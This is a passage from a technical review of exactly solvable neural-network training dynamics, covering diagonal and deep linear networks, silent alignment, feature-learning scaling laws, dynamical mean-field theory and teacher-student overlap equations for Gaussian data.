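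The same equation appears in diagonal linear networks, in which every input coordinate has its own weights. The output is f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ with βᵢ = ½(gᵢ² − hᵢ²), and all the trainable numbers gᵢ and hᵢ start at the same value ε. In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025), the equation for unlimited data and no weight decay is

dβ/dt = √(β² + ε⁴) · (β* − β),

where β* is the target coefficient. Apart from a factor of two in the time, this is the two-weight equation with ε² in place of λ/2. A large ε gives lazy training, in which all the coefficients approach their targets together in a time of order 1/ε². With a small ε, the loss first stays on a plateau and then falls over a time of order ln(1/ε), as the network picks up the coefficients one by one.

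Weight decay can move a network from the lazy regime to the rich one. With decay strength r and a large ε, the network first fits the data lazily and generalizes poorly. The decay shrinks the ε⁴ term until, at t ≈ 2 ln(ε)/r, the dynamics become rich and the network moves to a sparse solution that generalizes. For ε = 10 and r = 0.01, the lazy fit takes time of order 0.01, and the rich dynamics begin at about t = 460. Researchers call this kind of late improvement on new data grokking.

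When examples are limited, random correlations in the data couple the coordinates. Nishiyama and Imaizumi use dynamical mean-field theory to replace the coupled coordinates with one typical coordinate. With half as many examples as coordinates and no weight decay, they find that a smaller ε leads to a sparser solution and a lower test error when the target is sparse, but slower convergence. The sparsity is relative to the input coordinates chosen in advance, because a diagonal network can change the size of each coordinate's contribution but can't rotate to a better set of directions.

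### Silent alignment

Networks usually start from random weights that favour no particular mode, so it is surprising that the aligned solution of Saxe and colleagues works as well as it does. While the weights are small, the cubic terms are negligible and the matrix equations become linear:

dW₁/dt ≈ W₂ᵀC,  dW₂/dt ≈ CW₁ᵀ.

The part of the weights along mode k grows as e^(sₖt). If the product W₂W₁ starts at size about ρ, its part along mode k grows as ρ·e^(2sₖt), which stays small until t ≈ ln(1/ρ)/(2sₖ). The ratio of two modes doesn't depend on ρ. With s = 3 and s = 1, the ratio of the strong mode to the weak one grows by a factor of e^(4t), which is about 55 at t = 1. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, the strong mode becomes visible in the loss only at t ≈ 3.1 and the weak one at t ≈ 9.2. By then the weights already point in the right directions, so the aligned solution describes the rest of training.

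Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) named this early phase silent alignment because the features turn towards the task while the loss stays flat. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026), Martin, Bach and Biroli work out what happens when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion, so that the network has to learn very many modes. They start with W₂ = 0 and a random W₁ with perpendicular rows of length √(2ρ), which satisfies the imbalance condition of the Riccati solution. They then apply random matrix theory to that solution to get formulas for the distribution of singular values and for the distance between the learned directions and the final ones.

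For small ρ, the directions align in a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its starting value. At the later time t = m·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned all the singular values above 1/(2m) and essentially none below, if it has enough hidden units. In a small network, the loss therefore falls in steps, one per mode. With very many modes, the steps merge, and the boundary between learned and unlearned singular values moves continuously down the spectrum. Simulations with 500 inputs matched both the alignment stage and the learning stage.

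Having many modes slows the alignment. When a gap separates a singular value from the next one down, the error in the directions above the gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the gap. When the singular values are closely spaced and the network has too few hidden units for all of them, the squared error in the learned subspace falls only as 1/t.

The two stages separate cleanly only when the starting weights are very small. Martin and colleagues used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ for one comparison. With ρ = 0.01, the strong mode in the example above emerges at t ≈ 0.8. By then, its size relative to the weak mode has increased only about 20-fold, so alignment and growth partly overlap. In deeper networks, the wait before a mode grows varies as a power of the starting scale, not logarithmically. Atanasov and colleagues found numerically that in deeper networks with a single output, alignment still came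 first, but no longer on a separate timescale. Whitening may matter less, because the input covariance drops out of the equations while the weights are small. Martin and colleagues therefore expect the early alignment to occur without whitening, though their proofs assume it.

### Word embeddings and scaling laws

Some models outside the usual toy tasks lead to nearly the same equations. One is symmetric matrix factorization, which looks for a matrix W such that WWᵀ is close to a given symmetric matrix. Under gradient flow from an aligned start, the learned strength u of the component with positive eigenvalue s obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u), up to a choice of time unit. *Closed-form training dynamics reveal learned features and linear structure in Word2Vec-like models* (Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese, 2025) uses this setting to study models similar to word2vec, a method that learns a vector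 for each word from the words that occur near it. The rows of W serve as the word vectors, and they acquire their components in order of eigenvalue, largest first.

A second application is to scaling laws, the empirical rules that a network's loss falls as a power of training time, model size or amount of data. Kernel theories predict such laws, but in several experiments networks that learned features improved faster than predicted. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) presents a solvable model for working out when feature learning should produce this faster improvement.

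The model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK, which are nonlinear functions of x. Its N features are linear combinations of these eigenfunctions, and training changes both the combinations and the readout weights. A richness parameter γ sets how fast the combinations change, and γ = 0 gives the lazy limit. Updates to the combinations go through a fixed projection onto the N initial features. Without this modification, even a network with N = 1 could fit the whole target.

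Two exponents, ν and β, describe the data. The k-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls as k^(−ν), and the part of the target beyond the first k eigenfunctions falls as k^(−νβ). A small β means much of the target lies in directions that the initial kernel learns slowly. Bordelon and colleagues call a task hard if β < 1 and easy if β > 1.

In the lazy limit, a very large network has learned the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t after training for time t, so the loss falls as t^(−β). Feature learning speeds this up. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the growing features have the effect of replacing t with t + γt^(2−χ). For a hard task, the second term eventually dominates, and the loss falls as t^(−β(2−χ)). The exponent has to agree with the one assumed at the outset, so χ = β(2 − χ), or

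χ = 2β/(1 + β).

For an easy task, the second term grows more slowly than t, and the exponent stays at β. Feature learning still lowers the loss there, but only by a constant factor.

With β = 0.4, the exponent rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. Cutting the loss to a tenth then takes about 56 times as much training, compared with 316 times in the lazy limit. As β approaches zero, feature learning comes closer to doubling the exponent. In this model, feature learning speeds up training, but the loss that remains after unlimited training depends on the network size N with the same exponent in both regimes.

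Simulations of the model followed the full theory closely, including the effects of finite N. Bordelon and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on functions on a circle and convolutional networks on images, and found the same division between hard and easy tasks. In many cases, the spectrum of the initial kernel was enough to predict how the test loss would fall. They argue that real data sets tend to be hard in this sense, so the improvement should be common. The prediction requires no measurement of the trained network, but it gives little information about the features. These features stay within the span of the initial ones, and training can only change how much weight each direction gets.

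### What linearity excludes

Simon and colleagues list several behaviours that linear networks share with ordinary ones, including sudden drops in the loss, strong effects of the starting weights, and oscillations at large learning rates. They also compare the preference for strong modes to the way nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This resemblance helps explain why linear networks are useful, but the exact solutions depend on the data in a very restricted way.

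For whitened inputs, the training equations depend on the data only through the correlation matrix C. Without whitening, they also depend on the input covariance, but on no other property of the data. Two data sets with the same C and input covariance therefore produce exactly the same training run, even if they differ in other ways.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is their product. The target is uncorrelated with either coordinate alone, so C is zero. No mode grows, and the network learns to output zero. A two-layer ReLU network can fit this target with a frozen NTK, without changing its features. Even when C isn't zero, the hidden units of a linear network can only compute weighted sums of the input coordinates. Saxe and colleagues describe the accuracy of their linear networks on MNIST as grossly inferior to that of nonlinear networks.

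The solutions can still describe the beginning of training in some nonlinear networks. A tanh unit is almost linear when its input is small, so a tanh network with small starting weights behaves at first like a linear one. The approximation fails once the weights grow large enough for the curvature of tanh to matter. A ReLU network has no such initial linear phase, because the ReLU has a kink at zero and so stays nonlinear however small the weights are.

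## Dynamical mean-field theory of very wide networks

Mean-field theory keeps the activation function φ, which linear networks drop, and simplifies the network by making it infinitely wide. It uses the 1/n output scaling, so training stays rich in this limit. The random differences between neurons in a layer average out at infinite width, so the theory can describe the network by the statistics of one typical neuron instead of the individual weights.

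### A moving cloud of neurons

For a two-layer network, write the output as

f(x) = (1/(γ₀n)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

The number γ₀ is the richness parameter, defined so that a fixed value means equally rich training at every width. With a learning rate of γ₀²n, gradient flow on the squared loss moves neuron i according to

daᵢ/dt = γ₀ Σⱼ eⱼ φ(wᵢ·xⱼ),  dwᵢ/dt = γ₀ aᵢ Σⱼ eⱼ φ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ,

where eⱼ = yⱼ − f(xⱼ) is the current error on training example j. Every neuron obeys the same equations, and the other neurons affect it only through the errors. It therefore doesn't matter which neuron has which weights, only what fraction of the neurons have each combination of a and w. If ρ(a, w) is the density of neurons with those weights, then f(x) is the average of aφ(w·x) over ρ, divided by γ₀, and the density obeys

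∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv).

The components of the velocity v are the right-hand sides of the two neuron equations. The equation describes a fluid whose particles are neurons, so the density in a region changes only when neurons cross its boundary. Physicists call such a theory mean-field because each particle responds only to an average over all of them, and *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) traces the name of the neural-network version to this usage in physics.

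Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, proved that the equation approximates stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few random examples, and gave explicit error bounds for finite networks. They also point out a constraint on the learned features. While the neurons form two separate groups, the fraction in each group can't change, because a neuron can't jump from one to the other. The equation in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) includes an output multiplier α, which puts a factor of 1/α in each neuron's velocity, so the same equation also covers the lazy regime.

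The equation is compact but hard to solve directly. The density is defined over a space with one dimension for each weight of a neuron. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, that is 785 dimensions, too many to cover with a grid. Following a large random sample of neurons avoids the grid, but it is the same as training a wide network.

### The two-layer equations

When the training set is small, there is a more economical description. A neuron's incoming weights matter only through its pre-activations h(x) = w·x, the sums that it feeds into φ. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, use these in place of the weights. For two layers, their equations are

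dh(x)/dt = γ₀ a Σⱼ eⱼ φ′(h(xⱼ)) (x·xⱼ),

da/dt = γ₀ Σⱼ eⱼ φ(h(xⱼ)),

Φ(x, x′) = ⟨φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))⟩,

G(x, x′) = ⟨a² φ′(h(x)) φ′(h(x′))⟩,

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ [Φ(x, xⱼ) + (x·xⱼ) G(x, xⱼ)] eⱼ.

The first two lines describe one neuron. Angle brackets denote an average over a neuron's random starting values, where a is a standard Gaussian and the values h(x) are Gaussian with covariance x·x′. Φ is the feature kernel, here divided by the width. G is the gradient kernel, which compares how sensitive the output is to a neuron's pre-activation at two inputs. The bracket in the last line is the NTK, with the same two terms as in the finite network.

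The equations are circular because the errors determine how each neuron moves, the neurons determine the kernels, and the kernels determine the errors. A solution is self-consistent if averaging over the neuron paths gives the same kernels, and hence the same errors, that produced those paths.

For a linear φ and one-dimensional inputs, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The network is then a large number of two-weight models with random starting weights and a shared output. Let s be the target slope and u = ⟨aw⟩/γ₀ the learned slope, and define a rescaled time by dτ = γ₀(s − u)dt. For every neuron, the sum a + w grows as e^τ and the difference a − w shrinks as e^(−τ). The cloud of neurons in the (a, w) plane starts round and stretches along the line a = w. Averaging over the cloud gives

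u = sinh(2τ)/γ₀,  ⟨w²⟩ = cosh(2τ) = √(1 + γ₀²u²),

and so

du/dt = 2√(1 + γ₀²u²) · (s − u).

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the same equation for two-layer linear networks on whitened data, with u as the size of the output on the training set. For s = 1, it gives:

| Richness γ₀ | Feature kernel ⟨w²⟩ at the end | Time to reach u = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.331 |
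| 10 | 10.05 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 0.026 |

At γ₀ = 10, the cloud ends up about 4.5 times its initial length along the line a = w and about a fifth of its initial width across it. The equation for u also matches that of a single two-weight model with imbalance λ = 2/γ₀ between its layers, apart from a factor of γ₀ in the time. A random start therefore has the same effect on learning as unequal layers, even though the two layers here have equal weights on average.

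### Deep networks

A neuron between two hidden layers has n incoming and n outgoing weights, so it can't be represented as a point in a space whose dimension stays fixed as n grows. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020) attaches random labels to the neurons and treats the weights as functions of these labels. For two-layer networks, this framework reduces to the density equation. Bordelon and Pehlevan instead remove the weights from the description and follow the signals that pass through a neuron.

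The forward signal is the pre-activation h(x, t) at input x and training time t. The backward signal g(x, t) is the derivative of the output with respect to h, multiplied by γ₀n to keep it at order one. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives g = φ′(h)z, where z is a weighted sum of the backward signals from the next layer. In a two-layer network, z is the outgoing weight a.

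For every hidden layer ℓ, the theory has two kernels, which compare any two inputs at any two times:

Φ_ℓ(x, t; x′, t′) = ⟨φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x′, t′))⟩,  G_ℓ(x, t; x′, t′) = ⟨g(x, t) g(x′, t′)⟩.

The NTK at time t is the sum over layers ℓ of G_{ℓ+1} times Φ_ℓ, with both time arguments of each kernel set to t. Φ₀ is x·x′, and G for the layer after the last hidden layer is 1.

Each matrix of initial weights multiplies activations in the forward pass, and its transpose multiplies gradients in the backward pass. Training with those gradients changes the activations in the layer below, so they come to depend on the same matrix that multiplies them in the next forward pass. The input to a neuron is then no longer a sum of independent random terms, which complicates the calculation.

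*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how to handle this in a simpler system, where a large random symmetric matrix couples n variables. Suppose one new variable is added. The others affect it through a sum of many small random terms, which acts as Gaussian noise whose covariance between two times is the average correlation of the existing variables between those times. The new variable also slightly disturbs all the others, and these disturbances affect it later. The response function sets the strength of this feedback. It measures how much a small push on a variable at one time changes its value at a later time, averaged over all the variables. As n grows, random fluctuations in the correlation and response functions vanish, and the new variable evolves as if driven only by the noise and the feedback from its own past.

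The equations for a neuron in layer ℓ of a deep network have the same structure:

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σⱼ [A(x, t; xⱼ, s) + eⱼ(s) Φ_{ℓ−1}(x, t; xⱼ, s)] g(xⱼ, s),

z(x, t) = r(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σⱼ [B(x, t; xⱼ, s) + eⱼ(s) G_{ℓ+1}(x, t; xⱼ, s)] φ(h(xⱼ, s)).

Here u and r are Gaussian random functions of input and time, with covariances Φ_{ℓ−1} and G_{ℓ+1}, and represent the noise from the initial weights. The terms with the errors eⱼ come from the changes training has made to the weights. The response function A is 1/γ₀ times the average change in a layer-(ℓ−1) activation at time t when its backward noise r changes at an earlier time s. The response function B is the average response of a backward signal in layer ℓ + 1 to its forward noise. A is zero in the first hidden layer and B is zero in the last, so both are zero in a two-layer network. When γ₀ is zero, the integrals vanish and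 the neuron's signals are purely Gaussian, but in the rich regime they are non-Gaussian.

The original derivation uses a path integral, a sum over all possible histories of the network. At width n, a given set of kernels has a probability proportional to e^(nS), where S depends on the kernels but not on n. As n grows, the probability concentrates on the set of kernels that makes S stationary. S is stationary when the neuron averages reproduce the kernels. The method extends to other cases, such as convolutional networks, momentum and weight decay. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that it relies on heuristic techniques from physics and is not fully rigorous. It also takes the width to infinity while holding the number of examples and the training time fixed, and it may fail if these grow with the width.

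The expansion around the frozen NTK produces an endless chain of kernels. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the closure problem and note that theories of feature learning avoid it by choosing a limit or an assumption that makes the chain manageable. Mean-field theory closes the equations without cutting off the chain or assuming that features change little, but in a deep network it has to track the whole history of training.

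### Solving the equations

Except in special cases, the equations have no formula for a solution. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve them by repeated improvement:

1. Guess the kernels Φ and G and the response functions A and B for all layers, inputs and times.
2. Compute the NTK from the kernels, and integrate the equation for the predictions to get the errors over the whole training run.
3. For each layer, draw many random samples of the noise functions u and r, using the current kernels as their covariances.
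4. Solve the two equations for h and z for every sample. Each solution is the complete path of one imaginary neuron.
5. Average products of these paths to get new estimates of Φ and G, and average their derivatives with respect to the noise to get A and B.
6. Move the old kernels part of the way towards the new ones, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

In the deep-network experiments, each round replaced 60 per cent of the old kernel with the new estimate. Keeping part of the old kernel retains information from earlier samples, so each round needs fewer new ones. A network with three hidden layers took about 15 rounds.

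With N training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a table with NT rows and NT columns. For 100 inputs and 100 time steps, this gives 10⁸ entries, or 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. A network with three hidden layers needs ten such tables, counting the response functions. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare how the cost of the available methods grows. The values below ignore constant factors and use N = T = 100 and a width of 1,000:

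| Method | Memory | Time to compute the kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | n² = 10⁶ | Nn²T = 10¹⁰ |
| Frozen NTK | N² = 10⁴ | N² = 10⁴ |
| First correction in γ₀² | N⁴T = 10¹⁰ | N⁴T = 10¹⁰ |
| Full mean-field theory | N²T² = 10⁸ | N³T³ = 10¹² |

On this estimate, training the network is a hundred times faster than predicting its training. The theory takes less computation only when the width is much larger than NT, which here means well above 10,000. The calculation is even larger for convolutional networks because the kernels also need entries for every pair of positions in the images. With 32 × 32 positions, 100 images count as about 100,000 inputs, and a kernel for 100 time steps would have about 10¹⁴ entries.

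### Comparisons with trained networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The predictions matched the loss curves, the distribution of pre-activations before and after training, and the kernels in each layer. In tests at other widths, the predicted and measured kernels agreed nearly perfectly from about 500 neurons per layer upwards. In narrower networks, the feature kernels agreed least with the theory in the later layers and the gradient kernels in the early ones, because random errors accumulate as features are computed forwards through the network and gradients backwards.

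The theory also describes how pre-activations are distributed across neurons. In a two-layer ReLU network of width 2,000, this distribution stayed close to Gaussian when γ₀ was small. When γ₀ was large, it became skewed and heavy-tailed, as predicted. A kernel alone would not show this change because it contains only averages of products.

In a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 inputs with γ₀ = 1, only the full theory tracked both the loss and the feature kernels. Three approximations that require less computation, including the frozen NTK, failed to track at least one of them. The gradient-independence assumption treats the initial weights in the forward and backward passes as two unrelated random matrices, which amounts to setting A and B to zero. It works near the start of training and near the lazy regime, but underestimates how much the feature kernels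 change in rich training. This error appears only in deeper networks, because A and B are already zero in a two-layer network.

The third approximation expands the kernels in powers of γ₀². At first order, the relative change in the NTK is proportional to γ₀² times the depth, so the approximation gets worse with depth as well as richness. In the two-weight example, the exact feature kernel at the end of training is √(1 + γ₀²), and the first-order approximation is 1 + γ₀²/2. These are 1.41 and 1.5 at γ₀ = 1, but 10.05 and 51 at γ₀ = 10. Adding higher-order terms doesn't help when γ₀ exceeds one, because the series diverges.

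Solving the full theory was infeasible for a realistic image network, so Bordelon and Pehlevan tested one of its predictions, that training at large width depends on width and output scale only through γ₀. They trained convolutional networks with four hidden layers to distinguish boats from planes in CIFAR-10, using 250 or 500 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width. At equal γ₀, the two widths had nearly the same loss curves, and their last-layer feature kernels aligned with the labels at nearly the same rate. In a similar network with six hidden layers, the loss curves still agreed, but the kernels of the deeper layers differed more between widths. Richer networks trained faster but reached about the same final test accuracy. The experiment supports the scaling with γ₀ but doesn't test whether the equations predict the learned kernels on such a task.

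In the lazy limit, weight decay drives the NTK and the output of an infinitely wide ReLU network to zero, but rich training can prevent this collapse. For networks trained with weight decay whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, such as ReLU networks, the theory also gives a formula for the final function. This function is the one a kernel method would produce with the network's final NTK, so using the formula still requires calculating the features.

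### Tensor Programs and a cheaper limit

Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the same infinite-width limit earlier, using a framework called Tensor Programs. They write a network's whole computation, including its training steps, as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each neuron separately, then determine the distribution of a typical neuron after each operation. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that their own equations describe the same random process when γ₀ = 1 and training steps are discrete. This agreement is good evidence for the equations, since the two derivations have little in common.

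According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, computing the limit exactly with Tensor Programs takes exponential time. Their own solver takes polynomial time because it estimates the averages from random samples, which adds sampling noise to its results.

In 2022, Yang, Santacroce and Hu reduced the amount of computation needed by changing the training algorithm. They use a projected version of gradient descent, whose infinite-width limit is easy enough to compute for the whole of CIFAR-10. The infinitely wide network still learns features, but these may differ from the features that ordinary gradient descent would produce. The method is therefore more useful for obtaining an infinitely wide network that works on real data than for predicting a given training run.

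### Fluctuations at finite width

Every random start leads to the same kernels at infinite width, but at finite width n the kernels vary around these values by about 1/√n. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates this variation by expanding around the rich limit. The probability e^(nS) is close to a Gaussian near its peak, so the curvature of S there determines how much the kernels and predictions vary. The result combines the variance that each kernel would have from averaging over a finite number of neurons with a set of sensitivities, which describe how an error in one kernel affects the predictions and all the other kernels during training.

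Unlike the 1/n corrections to the frozen NTK, this expansion remains valid however much the features change. It also predicts that rich training can make two-layer networks more alike. In the two-weight example, the calculation is exact. With n neurons, the NTK initially varies between random starts by a fraction of about 1/√n, and by the end of training the fraction has fallen to

1 / (√n · (1 + γ₀²)).

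For 100 neurons and γ₀ = 10, the variation falls from 10% to about 0.1%. The part of the kernel that grows during training depends on the target, which is the same for every initialization, and it eventually becomes much larger than the random part.

In deeper networks, rich training can also increase the variance of the kernels from layer to layer, but the feature kernels still grow faster than their fluctuations. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks that were wider or more richly trained gave more consistent outputs, as the theory predicts. But narrow networks trained at a noticeably different speed from wide ones, even after averaging over many networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this to a shift in the average NTK. They conclude that the first correction can describe simple tasks, but larger training sets and more realistic tasks seem to need higher-order corrections. The first correction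 is also harder to compute than the limit, because it depends on quantities that involve four activations at a time, while the kernels involve only two.

### Singular values that leave the bulk

One can also get a simpler answer by calculating only the strongest directions in the hidden weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) follows the singular values of each hidden weight matrix during training. At the start, the matrix is random, and its singular values fill a continuous range called the bulk. At each step, each training example adds a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a backward signal and a forward activation. When these additions are strong enough, a few singular values leave the bulk and become outliers.

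The standard theory of this transition assumes that the added matrix is independent of the random one. For a large square random matrix whose bulk of singular values ends at 2, adding a rank-one matrix of strength θ has no visible effect on the largest singular value until θ exceeds 1, when an outlier appears at θ + 1/θ. A network can therefore learn something in a layer before the change is visible in that layer's singular values.

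In a trained network, the additions depend on the initial weights, for the same reason that the neuron equations contain response functions. Lauditi and colleagues therefore first solve the mean-field equations for the correlation and response functions, then use these to build a 4S × 4S matrix, where S is the number of rank-one additions. There is an outlier at every value where the determinant of this matrix is zero. The computation needed for this second step grows as S³, and S is the batch size times the number of training steps, so a long run requires a lot of computation even though the answer is only a few numbers.

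The predictions matched a tanh network with three hidden layers that learned a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input. For larger networks, Lauditi and colleagues checked only the qualitative behavior. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a few outliers separated from a bulk that stayed in place, and these outliers evolved similarly at widths from 256 to 2,048.

This description failed on tasks with many possible outputs. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the bulk changed shape. It changed more in small language models, which have about 50,000 possible next tokens but hidden layers of at most 1,536 units, so a few outliers can't summarize what these networks learn. To account for this, Lauditi and colleagues analyse a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width. The bulk also changes shape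 in this model, but the calculation covers only a single training step.

### How much of the complexity is necessary

Dynamical mean-field theory gives the whole training path, applies to many architectures, and needs no fitting to the run it predicts. The main objection to it is that it replaces one large calculation with another, since it has far too many unknowns to count as a short one. Zhang and colleagues make a different criticism, that theories starting from a specific description of how features evolve give precise results but don't explain why the changing features favour certain directions, such as smooth functions.

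Deep linear networks are much simpler to solve. The noise enters linearly, so the averages over neurons have explicit formulas and step 3 of the solver is unnecessary. The solver only has to iterate algebraic equations for the kernels, and it converges in about five to ten rounds. These equations hold for any training inputs and for random initial weights, unlike the solutions that require weights aligned with the data. The tables still have NT rows in general, but for whitened inputs only the direction of the target matters, so the tables need only T rows, regardless of the number of examples. For 100 inputs and 100 time steps, this reduces the number of entries from 10⁸ to 10⁴. With two linear layers, the equations also stop depending on the history, and for whitened inputs they reduce to the single equation for u.

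The two-layer nonlinear network is an intermediate case. It still needs an average over sampled neurons, but only kernels at equal times, so the calculation can move forward step by step without storing earlier values. The full set of two-time kernels is needed only for networks that are both deep and nonlinear, as almost all networks in use are.

Even before they are solved, the equations imply the scaling with γ₀ that the boat-and-plane experiment supported. They also imply that features change less in a network's wider layers. In convolutional networks that add channels with depth, most feature learning should therefore happen in the early layers, a prediction that Bordelon and Pehlevan left for later work to test.

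The amount of computation depends on the number of examples N because the theory tracks the network's response to each training input separately. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest averaging over the data as well as over the neurons, or using each example only once. This requires an assumption about how the inputs are distributed, which the theory has not required so far.

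## Summary-variable equations for Gaussian data

Averaging over the data is much easier when the inputs are Gaussian and the network uses each example only once. Statistical physicists worked out this case in the 1990s for two-layer networks with a few hidden units. Their equations contain neither the individual weights nor the training examples. They require an input with many coordinates and a target function that depends on only a few directions in the input space. Simon and colleagues list such targets among the field's solvable settings.

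### Overlaps in place of weights

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, train a student network with K hidden units to imitate a teacher network with M. The teacher supplies the target function

y = Σₚ φ(bₚ·x),

where the direction vectors bₚ stay fixed and φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. The student has the same form, f(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), and only its incoming weights wᵢ change. A target that depends on x only through M projections is a multi-index function, or a single-index function if M = 1.

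The d input coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance one. The loss on an example depends on x only through the student's pre-activations hᵢ = wᵢ·x and the teacher's projections zₚ = bₚ·x. These K + M numbers are jointly Gaussian, so their covariances determine their whole distribution:

⟨hᵢhⱼ⟩ = wᵢ·wⱼ = Qᵢⱼ,  ⟨hᵢzₚ⟩ = wᵢ·bₚ = Rᵢₚ.

The covariances of the zₚ are inner products of the teacher's directions and never change. The loss averaged over all inputs therefore depends only on the overlaps Q and R. For example, with one unit in each network and weight vectors of length one, this loss is 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2), which falls from 1/3 at R = 0 to 0 at R = 1.

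The overlaps also determine their own rates of change. After each example, the student moves by

wᵢ → wᵢ + (η/d) δᵢx,  δᵢ = φ′(hᵢ)(y − f(x)),

where η sets the learning rate. Taking the inner product with bₚ shows that Rᵢₚ changes by (η/d)δᵢzₚ. The product wᵢ·wⱼ changes by (η/d)(δᵢhⱼ + δⱼhᵢ), plus a term (η²/d²)δᵢδⱼ|x|², in which |x|² is close to d. Each step moves the overlaps by only about 1/d, so the randomness of single examples averages out over many steps. If time t is the number of examples divided by d, the result for large d is

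dRᵢₚ/dt = η⟨δᵢzₚ⟩,

dQᵢⱼ/dt = η⟨δᵢhⱼ + δⱼhᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδⱼ⟩.

The averages on the right depend only on the overlaps, so the equations are closed. When the activation is the error function, these averages have explicit formulas. The η² term comes from training on one example at a time and becomes negligible in the gradient-flow limit. The equations assume a fresh example at each step, because reusing examples would make the weights depend on the inputs, and the pre-activations would no longer be Gaussian.

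Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that the overlaps stay within order 1/√d of the solution over any fixed range of t. Their proof also covers trainable output weights, but it requires a bounded activation function with a bounded derivative, which excludes the ReLU. They count K² + KM equations for the overlaps. For a student and a teacher with four hidden units each and 784 inputs, this gives 32 equations, compared with 3,136 incoming student weights. In a single training run of that size, the loss closely followed the prediction.

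These equations track features as weight directions. R measures how strongly each hidden unit responds to each direction that matters for the target.

### The plateau and specialization

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and three perpendicular teacher directions of length one. The loss falls quickly at first and then stays almost constant for a long time. On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. For small η and K = M, the values are

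Rᵢₚ = 1/√(K(2K − 1)),  Qᵢⱼ = 1/(2K − 1),

or about 0.26 and 0.2 for K = 3. All three student vectors point along the sum of the teacher's directions. The loss there is 0.0203, while a student that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. The network has thus removed 96 per cent of the loss before any hidden unit has a feature of its own.

The symmetric state is a fixed point, but an unstable one. If one student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit and correspondingly less with the others, the loss doesn't change to first order, but the difference grows exponentially. Its time constant is

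τ = (π/2Kη) · (2K − 1)^(1/2) · (2K + 1)^(3/2),

which approaches 2πK/η for large K. With K = 3 and η = 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of e every 217d examples. Eventually each student unit specializes in a different teacher unit, and the loss falls to zero unless the learning rate is too high.

The length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the initial differences between overlaps. For random weights these differences are about 1/√d, so the equations predict when the plateau ends only if their initial conditions include these small differences. The differences also determine which student unit learns to match which teacher unit.

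Surplus student units lengthen the plateau. According to *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), its length is proportional to K and its height doesn't depend on K. Goldt and colleagues used the symmetry between units to reduce the equations to eight for any K ≥ M, and then calculated what happens to the surplus units when the labels are noisy. With fixed output weights and small η, the final loss is

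(σ²η/2π) · (K − M + M/√3),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The M units that have found a teacher unit account for the last term. Each of the others finds no direction to learn and adds an error by fitting noise. In simulations with five student units and two teacher units, ReLU students didn't specialize in this way, and all of their units kept some overlap with the teacher's. Specialization therefore depends on the activation function as well as the target.

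### One hidden direction

With a single target direction b and a single student vector w of length one, the only remaining summary variable is the overlap m = w·b. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d, and the question is how long training takes to make it substantial.

The answer follows from the Hermite expansion of the activation function. Hermite polynomials are the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is a standard Gaussian. After rescaling to unit variance, the polynomials of degree j in two Gaussian variables with correlation m have correlation mʲ, and polynomials of different degrees have none. If student and teacher share an activation function with coefficients uⱼ in this expansion, the average loss is

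L = Σⱼ uⱼ²(1 − mʲ).

Gradient flow with w held at length one then gives

dm/dt = (1 − m²) Σⱼ j uⱼ² mʲ⁻¹.

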